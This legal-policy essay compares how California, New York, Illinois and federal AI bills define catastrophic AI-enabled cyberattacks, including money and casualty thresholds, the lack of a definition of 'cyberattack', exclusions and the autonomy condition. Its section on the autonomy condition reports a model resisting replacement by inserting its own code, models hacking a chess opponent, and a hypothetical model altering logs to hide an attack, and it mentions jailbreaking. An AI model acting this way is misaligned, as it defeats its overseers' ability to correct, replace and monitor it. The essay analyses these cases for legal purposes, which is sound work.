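# Money and casualty thresholds for AI cyberattacks in US state laws, and whether an international red line could use them

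## The California bills and the laws that followed them

California, New York and Illinois each have a law aimed at the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California set the pattern. Its legislature passed a bill called SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The three laws and the vetoed bill all define how much harm counts as a catastrophe, mostly in numbers, and include some cyberattacks that involve AI.

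The laws apply to frontier models. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on extra data). A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers.

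A severity threshold is the amount of harm, in money or in people hurt, at which a legal rule begins to apply. SB 53 sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Legislators had practical reasons to use figures. Without them, a developer told to manage "catastrophic" risk could decide for itself what counted as catastrophic, and a state attorney general who disagreed would have only that word to argue from. Figures also exclude routine harm. If a chatbot helps a thief write a convincing scam email, for example, ordinary criminal law already covers the thief.

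An AI law also needs a reason to cover a harm besides its size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators two and a half weeks before the signing, traces the definition to advice from experts whom Newsom had convened. They told policymakers to look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI models add to the risk already posed by older technology such as search engines. The committee applied that test to cyberattacks, reasoning that a large attack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the exploitable weaknesses without help. This test explains why the definition lists particular kinds of conduct by a model, but the committee's account of the definition gives no reason for the figures, such as why the threshold is 50 people rather than 20 or 100.

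An international red line is a limit, agreed between countries, on what AI systems may do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. If it is to cover cyberattacks, its drafters have to decide which ones are bad enough to count. California has faced the same question and tried two answers.

### The two definitions side by side

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the term "critical harm" for the harms it was meant to prevent. SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk." The wording of SB 53 below comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the signed act.

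| Element | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | SB 53, as signed on 29 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | At least $500 million of damage, adjusted yearly for inflation from 2026 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, "tangible or intangible"; no inflation adjustment |
| People | "Mass casualties", with no number given | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people |
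| Target | Critical infrastructure: assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state | Any target |
| The model's act | "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" the attack | The model itself "engaging in conduct" that is a cyberattack |
| Human oversight | No condition in the infrastructure clause; a separate clause on crimes committed by a model required "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
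| Single or repeated attacks | "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | "a single incident" |
| Exclusions | Information an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere; harm done through other software to which the model made no material contribution; harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable | Information publicly accessible in substantially similar form elsewhere; harm done with other software to which the model made no material contribution; lawful activity of the federal government; falls in the value of equity |

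SB 53, in the right-hand column, dropped SB 1047's limit to critical infrastructure, so an attack on a retailer or a software company can count if the losses are large enough. On nearly everything else it is narrower. For example, a criminal gang might get exact instructions from a model and then shut down a regional power grid itself, causing $2 billion of damage. That was close to the central case of SB 1047, but it falls outside SB 53's cyberattack clause at any level of damage because people carried out the attack.

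Both texts also covered harms other than cyberattacks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SB 1047 ended its list with a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity". SB 53 has no such clause, but it has a category for a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and some cyberattacks could also fall under that category.

The two terms also name different kinds of things. Critical harm was an outcome, the casualties or the damage, while catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of an outcome, so its definition includes probability. SB 1047 left probability to its operative rules, which referred to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A drafter who copies either definition without the rules around it will therefore end up with a different kind of rule from the one California wrote.

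### What SB 1047 would have done with its definition

SB 1047 used critical harm to decide whether a company could release a model at all. Its central prohibition barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public or to customers if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bar extended to the developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. (A covered model, SB 1047's counterpart of a frontier model, was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or a sufficiently expensive fine-tuned version of one.)

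Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure for critical harm. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling such harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care that any critical harm could be traced back to the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, defined as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. The theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) was one example.

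The penalties did not depend on the $500 million threshold, which defined the disasters that developers had to guard against. The attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one, if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the bottom of the covered range, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. A single injury could have been enough if it resulted from the developer breaking one of the bill's rules.

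### The veto and the narrower law

Newsom's objections were mostly about which models the bill covered. In the part of his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the basic functions of a large system, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only law might be justified.

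That extract does not criticize the $500 million figure, the words "mass casualties" or the cyberattack clause, so the veto is poor evidence that SB 1047 set its severity threshold in the wrong place. SB 53 did little to address the complaint about size, since it still selects models by the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test.

SB 53 changed the consequence of crossing the severity threshold. It does not ban release. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.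 All frontier developers, not only large ones, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One of the four kinds of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. For this kind, the severity threshold decides whether a company has to report an actual attack.

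The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. They face a penalty if they fail to publish or send a required document, make a false or misleading statement, fail to report an incident, or depart from their own framework. SB 53 uses its threshold to define which dangers developers must write about, so a company that openly judged its model to carry a catastrophic risk and released it anyway would break none of these rules, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

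SB 53 also uses its definition of catastrophic risk to protect whistleblowers. Employees whose job is to manage critical safety incidents may disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, and their employer may not retaliate. For this purpose, SB 53 repeats the whole definition but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", which means any general-purpose model trained on broad data, whatever its size. The protection therefore also covers warnings about models below the 10^26 threshold.

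The committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch" bill. Amendments had made it lighter by removing independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and limited some categories of incident to those in which harm occurs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed it.

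California set a lower harm threshold for the stricter of its two bills. The bill with a ban on release used $500 million, while the disclosure law used $1 billion. If legislators had matched the threshold to the burden on companies, the ban would probably have had the higher one, because describing a risk is a light burden. This is a reason for caution about using the $1 billion figure in a different kind of rule.

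SB 53 has no built-in way to revisit the figure either. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but the requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York and Illinois

The first text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, set the severity threshold at 100 people or $1 billion. An amendment in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's client alert, confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same computing and revenue tests. The amendment kept the money figure at $1 billion but cut the casualty figure by about half, so the law now covers incidents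 that harm fewer people. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million.

Enforcement in New York begins in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership and contact details with a new office in the Department of Financial Services every two years. The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

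Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The engrossed bill, the version that incorporates a chamber's amendments before final passage, has California's definition almost word for word: more than 50 people, more than $1 billion, a single incident, no meaningful human oversight. It also has the same three exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and other software, but it adds to the enforcement provisions. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, with no financial interest on either side, and publish a summary of the findings. California's legislators had dropped the audit requirement to get SB 53 passed. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York.

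The definition shared by three large states is better evidence of a wish for uniform rules than of a consensus on how much harm is catastrophic. New York gave up its own casualty figure in an amendment that generally brought its law into line with California's, and a company that operates in all three states benefits considerably from assessing one kind of risk instead of three. The common wording shows that legislatures can agree on a text like this, but it adds little to the case for the specific figures of 50 people or $1 billion, because only California seems to have started from them.

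### The federal bills

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law, but in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a comparison by a privacy research group, the draft largely reuses the states' definition of catastrophic risk but does not require the harm to arise from a "single incident".

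Those two words matter a great deal for cyberattacks because attacks often come in campaigns. If the same model carried out ten attacks that cost $150 million each, together they would pass $1 billion, but none would reach it alone. The state laws require a single incident to reach the threshold. The federal draft would leave room to add the losses up, which SB 1047 expressly allowed with its phrase "series of cyberattacks". But omitting the two words is a weaker instruction than expressly allowing losses to be added, and a court could still disagree about which attacks belong together. An aggregation rule, which says whether losses from several attacks may be added together to reach a threshold, would settle the point.

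The draft differs from the state laws in other ways. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a critical safety incident would not require actual harm, and that a developer would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer at all. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes fines of up to $1 million a day and a three-year suspension of state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. The Forum expected the suspension to affect the California, New York and Illinois acts most. The draft's sponsors took the definition from those acts.

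Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors turned the frontier part of the draft into a separate bill in July. *US HB9925* (2026), a record from the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. A summary by another tracker, BillTrack50 (2026), gives the bill's threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage.

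This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would attach stronger powers to the definition than the states do. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the federal government could order restrictions on a frontier model when a catastrophic risk is imminent. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and defying it could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. This use of the threshold is closer to its role in SB 1047, where it was a condition for stopping a model. The bill also defines mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable when it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. An international red line would exclude this balancing test because it holds whatever the benefit.

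The figures are also used outside legislatures. In October, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* that a bill proposed by Anthropic sets the threshold at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

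## Which attacks count: the target, the act and the model's contribution

The severity thresholds apply only to events that meet other conditions. The event must be a cyberattack, and the model must have contributed enough to it. SB 1047's infrastructure clause also requires a particular kind of target. An event that fails one of these conditions can fall outside the definitions even if it costs $10 billion.

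### No definition of "cyberattack"

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 defines "cyberattack". Any sensible definition would include ransomware that locks a hospital's records or a flood of traffic that knocks a bank offline. It is less clear whether the term covers data theft, since an intruder can copy ten million customer records without damaging or disrupting any system.

A California court would probably start with the state's own computer-crime statute, the California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024), which does not use the word "cyberattack". The section lists fourteen offences, including copying data without permission, deleting data, disrupting a service, introducing a virus and accessing a system without permission. It also defines a narrower term, "injury", as altering, deleting, damaging or destroying a system or its data, or denying access to legitimate users. The theft of the customer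 records would count as a cyberattack if the court took the word to mean any offence under Section 502, but not if it took the word to mean "injury", which does not cover copying.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes the same split. The U.S. Code's *§ 1030* treats obtaining information from a computer without authorization and causing damage as separate offences, and it defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or systems. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that definition to a company that had used an automated program to download county records in bulk, according to Justia's *Fidlar Techs v. LPS Real Estate Data Solutions, Inc* (2016). The counties allegedly lost printing fees, but the court found no damage because the program had altered nothing and disrupted no one else's service. A district court took the same view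 of "mere copying" in a 2018 dispute over sales listings, according to Proskauer's *CFAA and Breach of Contract Claims Dismissed in Website Data Scraping Suit*. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 2021 that the CFAA's definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files.

State and federal law also differ on the misuse of a valid login. The Supreme Court's case concerned a man who looked up a license plate for an improper purpose in a law enforcement database he had permission to use. He did not violate the CFAA, because that part of the database was open to him. Section 502 may be stricter. As Blavin (2015) explained, the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Christensen* that the California offence requires only unauthorized taking or use of data, not unauthorized access. Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California*,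 a law firm's guide, notes that California's own courts are divided on this. The question matters for AI agents because they often work with passwords that a user or employer has given them. If an agent with a valid login copies a customer database to an outside server, that may be a computer crime in California but not under the CFAA.

California does define "cyberattack" in one place, a 2022 law on schools. The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *AB2355*, covered any attempt to "damage, disrupt, or gain unauthorized access to" a computer. The enacted definition is much narrower and close to Section 502's "injury". It covers altering, deleting, damaging or destroying systems or data through unauthorized access, or shutting out legitimate users, but not copying. The state's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, applied this definition in its *Report to California Legislature Regarding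 Cybersecurity Reporting Required by AB-2355* (2024). It counted 14 cyberattacks and 17 data breaches affecting school agencies in a year, and explained that some data breaches do not include a cyberattack. The centre is part of the Office of Emergency Services, so the office that receives incident reports under SB 53 is familiar with the narrow usage. Still, the definition applies only to the schools law, and according to California Statutes (2022) it is due to lapse on 1 January 2027.

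Under the text of SB 53, however, data theft probably counts, either as a cyberattack or as theft. The clause on cyberattacks also covers conduct that would be extortion or theft if a human had committed it. If a court decided that a model's copying of data was not a cyberattack, it might still treat the copying as theft, though it would have to decide whether an owner who still has the original has suffered a theft. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers, and in ordinary speech hacking includes breaking in to copy files.

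Borrowing a definition from criminal law would raise a further problem, because Section 502 punishes people who act "knowingly". For theft and extortion, SB 53 avoids the question of what a model knows by treating the conduct as if a human had committed it, but it does not do this for cyberattacks. A court that used Section 502 to define a cyberattack would have to either decide whether a model can act knowingly or ignore that requirement. A drafter could prevent most of these disputes by defining a cyberattack by what happens to the computers and data, and by stating whether copying data is enough.

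### Critical infrastructure "in the state"

Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), an asset, system or network counts as critical infrastructure if losing it would seriously weaken physical or economic security, public health or safety "in the state". The bill does not list qualifying sectors, and the damage an attack actually did is irrelevant at this step.

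Section 502 uses a similar term, "public safety infrastructure computer system", and defines it with examples. It includes systems owned, operated or used by water and wastewater plants, hospitals, emergency services, telecommunications companies, and gas and electric utilities. A list like this is easier to apply, but this one leaves out banks and payment networks, which SB 1047 could have reached through "economic security".

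SB 1047's definition also applies to assets, systems and networks, not to whole companies. An electric utility's control network would clearly qualify. Its billing server might not, even if an attack on the server cost the utility hundreds of millions of dollars, because customers would still have power without it.

The words "in the state" describe where the effect would fall, not where the asset is. A data centre in Virginia could qualify if California depended on it, but a power grid in Texas, however many people it served, would qualify only if its failure would have a debilitating effect in California. Once an asset qualified, however, the clause did not limit the $500 million to losses in California. The clause could therefore treat identical attacks on identical grids differently because California relied on only one of the grids. That is understandable in a state law, but other countries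 would have no reason to accept this distinction.

Malicious code aimed at an accounting firm might spread to hospitals through a shared supplier. SB 1047 covered damage from "cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", and in such a case a court would have had to decide whether "on" refers to what the attacker aimed at or to what the code hit.

SB 53 has no target condition, so these questions don't arise. The drawback is that a purely commercial loss above $1 billion counts just as much as a blackout. The money and casualty thresholds are the only way to distinguish attacks that endanger the public from those that are merely expensive.

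### How much the model has to contribute

SB 1047 required the model to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. SB 53 requires that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model "materially contribute" to it. Neither text defines "materially". In ordinary English, "enable" is the stronger word, because to enable a harm is to make it possible, or at least practical, while a contribution can be one of many. Suppose an experienced hacking group uses a model to finish an attack in two weeks instead of two months. The model has contributed a good deal, but whether it enabled the attack is debatable, since the group could have carried it out without the model.

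SB 53's causal wording is therefore looser than SB 1047's, but it will rarely affect the outcome of a case about a cyberattack, because the model itself must engage in the attack, and a model that does so will nearly always have contributed materially to the harm. Under SB 1047, a person could carry out the attack with the model's help, so the outcome would have depended far more on how much help was enough.

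Legislators limited that help with the phrase "precise instructions". A draft from June 2024 had no such limit, and its infrastructure clause covered damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model had "caused or enabled". Under the final text, a sequence of commands for one particular controller would have been enough, but a general lesson on how industrial controllers work would not. Much real assistance falls between these. A model might point out a flaw in a program without showing how to exploit it, or fix a bug in malware that the attacker wrote. Either could materially enable an attack without amounting to precise instructions for one.

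Early versions of the bill used a different test, based on marginal risk. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes rules for models with a "hazardous capability", meaning that someone could use the model to enable a listed harm that would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without any covered model. A developer could not have excused its own model by pointing to a rival's equally capable covered model, because the comparison was with having no covered model at all. The wording did not specify for whom the attack had to be more difficult, which matters because a model that turns a beginner into a competent intruder would barely help an intelligence agency.

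In June 2024 the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed removing the test. Its analysis gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The committee reasoned that the bill might not cover the robot, because its creator could just as easily have used a knife. The bill's author and sponsors had meant only to exempt information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee substituted an exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information. It called this solution imperfect. The exclusion would in effect give AI models some of the protections that websites have under Section 230, a federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for the possibility that information online had come from another advanced model.

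The change made the bill broader for some attacks and narrower for others. Like the stabbing robot, a model might carry out on its own an attack that a skilled human team could also have managed. The March test might not have covered that model, but the new exclusion would not have exempted it. A model might also lead a beginner through a published attack, answering questions and correcting mistakes. The March test would have covered this model because the beginner would have found the attack far harder alone, but the exclusion might have exempted it because all the information is public. Losing that coverage is serious for cyberattacks, because making known techniques usable by more people is one of the main ways a model could add risk.

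Some of the old test may have survived in SB 1047's exclusion for harm that the developer's own acts did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from August 2024, expected judges to apply a "but-for" test, asking whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway. On that reading, the bill would not have covered the experienced hackers who saved six weeks. But the bill does not use the phrase "but-for", and "materially enabled" would add little to "caused" if it covered only harms that could not have happened otherwise.

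### The exclusions

Both texts exclude harm from public information, but they describe that information differently. SB 1047's exclusion covered information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get. A paper on an open website would have qualified, while an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) on an invitation-only criminal forum would not. SB 53 instead requires the information to be public in "a substantially similar form". That requirement matters for hacking because the useful facts are often scattered. A model might use a public security notice, a product manual and three forum posts to build a working exploit that is not itself public.

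Certain AI models also do not count as public sources. SB 1047 disregarded only covered models and their derivatives, so a smaller model could serve as a public source. Releasing one capable small model could then have made a dangerous piece of knowledge "public" for every larger one. SB 53 prevents this by disregarding foundation models of any size. It does not clearly settle whether a model's output posted on an ordinary website has the website or the model as its source, a problem the committee raised in 2024, so a court would have to decide.

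The exclusion for public information applies to a model's outputs, and a model that attacks a network does so by outputting text commands. A developer could argue that the exclusion applies because every command is in a textbook. A court would probably reject this argument, since attackers rely heavily on known techniques and accepting it would mean the cyberattack clause covered few attacks.

Another exclusion concerns models combined with other software. SB 1047 excluded the harm if the model had made no material difference to "the other software's ability" to bring it about. SB 53 excludes the harm only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm itself. Suppose a model runs an ordinary network scanner and password-guessing program, choosing the targets and deciding what to try next. Both programs already had the abilities used in the attack, so a developer could have argued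 under SB 1047 that the model added nothing to them. That argument fails under SB 53 because the model's choices contributed to the harm. If the model had only translated the attackers' notes, the exclusion would probably apply under either text. SB 53's wording is better suited to AI agents, which do much of their work through existing tools.

Only SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The CFAA has a comparable exemption for lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence activity, but it also covers state and local police. SB 53's exclusion covers more kinds of activity, including lawful military operations, but only by the federal government. It doesn't exempt hacking by California's own police. It also doesn't exempt hacking by foreign governments, which is an obvious obstacle to using the clause between countries.

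### Three invented attacks

Assume that the losses in each of these cases are above both money thresholds.

A gang asks a model for a way into the controllers of California's power grid. The model finds an unknown flaw and writes working exploit code, which the gang then runs. SB 1047 would very likely have covered this, because the grid is critical infrastructure, the flaw was not public, and executable code is about as precise as instructions can be. Under SB 53, the gang appears to have carried out the attack, not the model. But Section 502 also makes it an offence to assist in providing a means of unlawful access. If a court drew its definition of "cyberattack" from the whole section, writing the exploit might itself be a cyberattack. Even then, SB 53 would probably not cover the case, because the gang directed the model and the autonomy condition would not be met.

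In the second case, a user asks for code that exploits a flaw in hospital software, and the model repeats an exploit that researchers published a year earlier. The user shuts down hospitals across California. Although the attack hit hospitals and the model gave precise instructions, SB 1047 would have excluded the harm because an ordinary person could have found the same code. SB 53 would exclude it for that reason and because a person carried out the attack. Slightly different facts could change the result. If the published code no longer worked and the model rewrote it for the current version of the software, the new code might not be public in a substantially similar form. If the model ran the published exploit itself, its conduct would cause the harm, and the exclusion for information should not apply.

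Finally, a model working on its own breaks into a large clothing retailer and encrypts its systems. SB 53 covers this attack whatever the retailer sells. SB 1047's infrastructure clause would not have applied, because California can manage without one clothing chain, though a dominant pharmacy chain might be different. But SB 1047 also had a clause on crimes committed by a model with limited human oversight, which applied whatever the target, and disrupting the retailer's computers is an offence under Section 502. A developer could still have argued that this clause did not apply, because it required a crime involving "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", while the Section 502 offence requires that the offender act "knowingly". If the model had only copied the retailer's customer records, SB 53's coverage would be less certain too, and would depend on whether copying counts as a cyberattack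 or as theft.

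## No meaningful human oversight: the autonomy condition

SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This condition probably excludes more attacks than any other part of the definition except the money and casualty figures, because the criminals and spies who use AI models usually direct them. SB 1047 had no such condition for attacks on critical infrastructure, and neither did the draft of SB 53 that legislators were considering two months before they passed the bill.

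### How the wording changed

In the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, only the clause on crimes committed by a model required the model to have acted with "limited" human oversight. It also covered "aiding and abetting" a crime, so a model could fall under it as an accomplice. Under SB 1047, a model "autonomously" doing something no user had requested could also be a reportable safety incident.

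In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an early, broadly worded draft of SB 53 that defined catastrophic risk through a list of "dangerous capabilities". One was the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". This item had no autonomy condition, and the help did not have to consist of precise instructions, so debugging an attacker's malware could have been enough. Only a separate item, covering extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies, required "limited human intervention".

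By September legislators had merged the two items into one that covered cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, all under the same autonomy condition. They had removed the word "assist" and replaced "limited human intervention" with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The draft had also referred to what a model had the capacity to do, whereas the signed text, the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things.

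The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" matters when people play a small but real part. Suppose a model spends a weekend attacking a bank, and its user checks in twice and redirects it once. That is limited oversight, so SB 1047's crime clause could have applied. Under SB 53, the single redirection may be enough to exclude the attack, because the condition fails if there was any meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision.

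### The reasons legislators gave

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that amendments had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and it listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among them. It gave no separate reason for the autonomy condition. The closest it came was to say that frontier models can operate with "minimal or no human prompting" and could therefore commit crimes in ways that earlier technology could not. This may explain why legislators worried about autonomous attacks. It can't explain why they stopped covering assistance to human attackers, because the committee had made the same remark in its July analysis, when the draft still covered such assistance.

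Industry's published objections don't show who wanted the autonomy condition either. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, one of them TechNet, sent a joint letter that the committee reprinted in part in September. In that extract, they objected to the revenue test, the whistleblower rules, the penalties and the handling of trade secrets, but did not mention the cyberattack clause. They may have raised the clause earlier, since they were responding to the amended bill and thanked its author for recent improvements. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reports that Anthropic gave technical assistance on the bill and that Senator Wiener held discussions with TechNet, but neither fact shows who wanted the condition. The public had little time to debate it, since the last amendments went into print late in the week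 before the committee's hearing on 11 September, and both houses had passed the bill by 13 September.

A reasonable argument still supports the condition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, points out that attackers and defenders use the same techniques. Companies hire people to break into their own networks, search for unknown flaws and take malware apart. If any assistance with a cyberattack counted, nearly every capable coding model would carry some catastrophic risk, and the term would no longer distinguish the most dangerous ones.

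That is a reason to limit assistance, but legislators could have limited it without removing it. SB 53's clause on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" to people, and legislators could have used the same phrase for cyberattacks. Since they kept assistance in one clause and deleted it from the other, a court would probably conclude that they meant to exclude assisted cyberattacks.

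### An attack that costs $5 billion

Suppose an extortion gang uses a frontier model to attack a large payment company. A gang member chooses the company, reads the model's reports, tells the model which systems to enter next and decides when to encrypt them. Unlike in the earlier power-grid example, the model carries out the attack itself. The attack destroys $5 billion of property. Under the plain text of SB 53, it falls outside the cyberattack clause because a person directed it.

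Prosecutors could charge the gang under ordinary criminal law. But the developer would not have to report the attack as harm from a catastrophic risk, even if its own records showed that the model had carried out most of the attack. An employee who had warned that gangs might use the model this way could not rely on SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk, unless the warning also concerned a danger the definition covers.

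The condition has less effect on the assessments that developers must make before any harm occurs. Those assessments cover foreseeable risks, and a model that can carry out most of an attack under human direction may soon be able to carry out all of it alone. A careful developer would treat the gang's attack as evidence of that risk and have a reason to study it, though the law would not require the developer to report it to the state.

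SB 53's clause on models that evade control has no autonomy condition, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), so it might seem to fill the gap. In the payment company case, the gang would probably have had to jailbreak the model first, which means tricking it into ignoring its safety training. Because the clause says "developer or user", one could argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control even though it obeys its user.

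The argument is weak because the gang did the evading and the model followed instructions. If every jailbreak counted, the autonomy condition would exclude very little, because most criminals who use a commercial model have to get around its developer's rules. In the committee's examples of models evading oversight, the models also acted against or around human instructions. In one experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its own code where the new version was meant to go. In another, models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, so the developer has little control left for the model to evade.

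The evasion clause is useful in a different situation, where a model hides an attack from attentive engineers by altering its logs. The developer could argue that the autonomy condition was not met because the engineers' supervision was serious and competent, but the evasion clause would still cover the attack. It would not cover an attack by a model that does what a criminal tells it to do.

### What "meaningful" could mean

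SB 53 does not define "meaningful" or specify whose oversight counts. People usually recommend human oversight of AI to prevent harm, but a gang member who supervises an attack is also a human overseeing a model, and he makes harm more likely. A court could decide that oversight is meaningful only if its purpose is to keep the model safe, and the $5 billion attack would then count after all. But almost every criminal attack would satisfy the condition on that reading, so legislators would have had little reason to add it. The words "intervention" and "supervision" also apply to criminals as easily as to engineers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that considers SB 53 too weak, summarises the clause as covering "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks", which is the more natural reading.

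If a criminal's supervision does count, a court still has to decide how much is enough. It could ask whether anyone had the power to stop the model, whether anyone had informed control (understood what the model was doing in time to change it), or how much of the work the human did compared with the model. The table applies these tests to three people who use a model to attack a company. "Met" means the autonomy condition is satisfied, so the attack can count under SB 53.

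| What the person does | Power to stop | Informed control | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a goal and leaves | Met, unless the person can still halt the model remotely | Met | Met |
| Approves each stage | Not met | Not met, unless the approvals are a formality | Probably met, if the model does nearly everything else |
| Watches but cannot keep up | Not met | Met | Met |

The easiest case is a person who sets a goal and leaves. The clause covers this, because oversight, intervention and supervision happen while a model is working, and an instruction comes before the work starts. One could object that choosing the victim is the most important decision in the attack, but that choice is part of the instruction. The committee's phrase "minimal or no human prompting" supports this reading, since a model that acts on one short instruction has had minimal prompting. Oddly, the clause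 therefore covers a criminal who starts the model and leaves, but not one who stays to steer it, even if they do the same damage.

A different California bill would have required a human to monitor an AI system and approve any plan or action it proposed, with some exceptions, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Someone who approves each stage of an attack does less than this, because one stage may contain thousands of actions. These approvals would still usually be meaningful, since refusing one would change what happened next. They would not be meaningful if the person approved a plan within two seconds and could not understand it.

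The tests differ most on a person who watches the attack but cannot keep up with it. He can stop it at any time by unplugging the computer, but he won't know that he should until it is over. If the power to stop the attack were enough, the word "meaningful" would add almost nothing, because nearly everyone who runs a model can switch it off. Courts generally try to avoid readings that leave a word with no effect, which favours requiring informed control.

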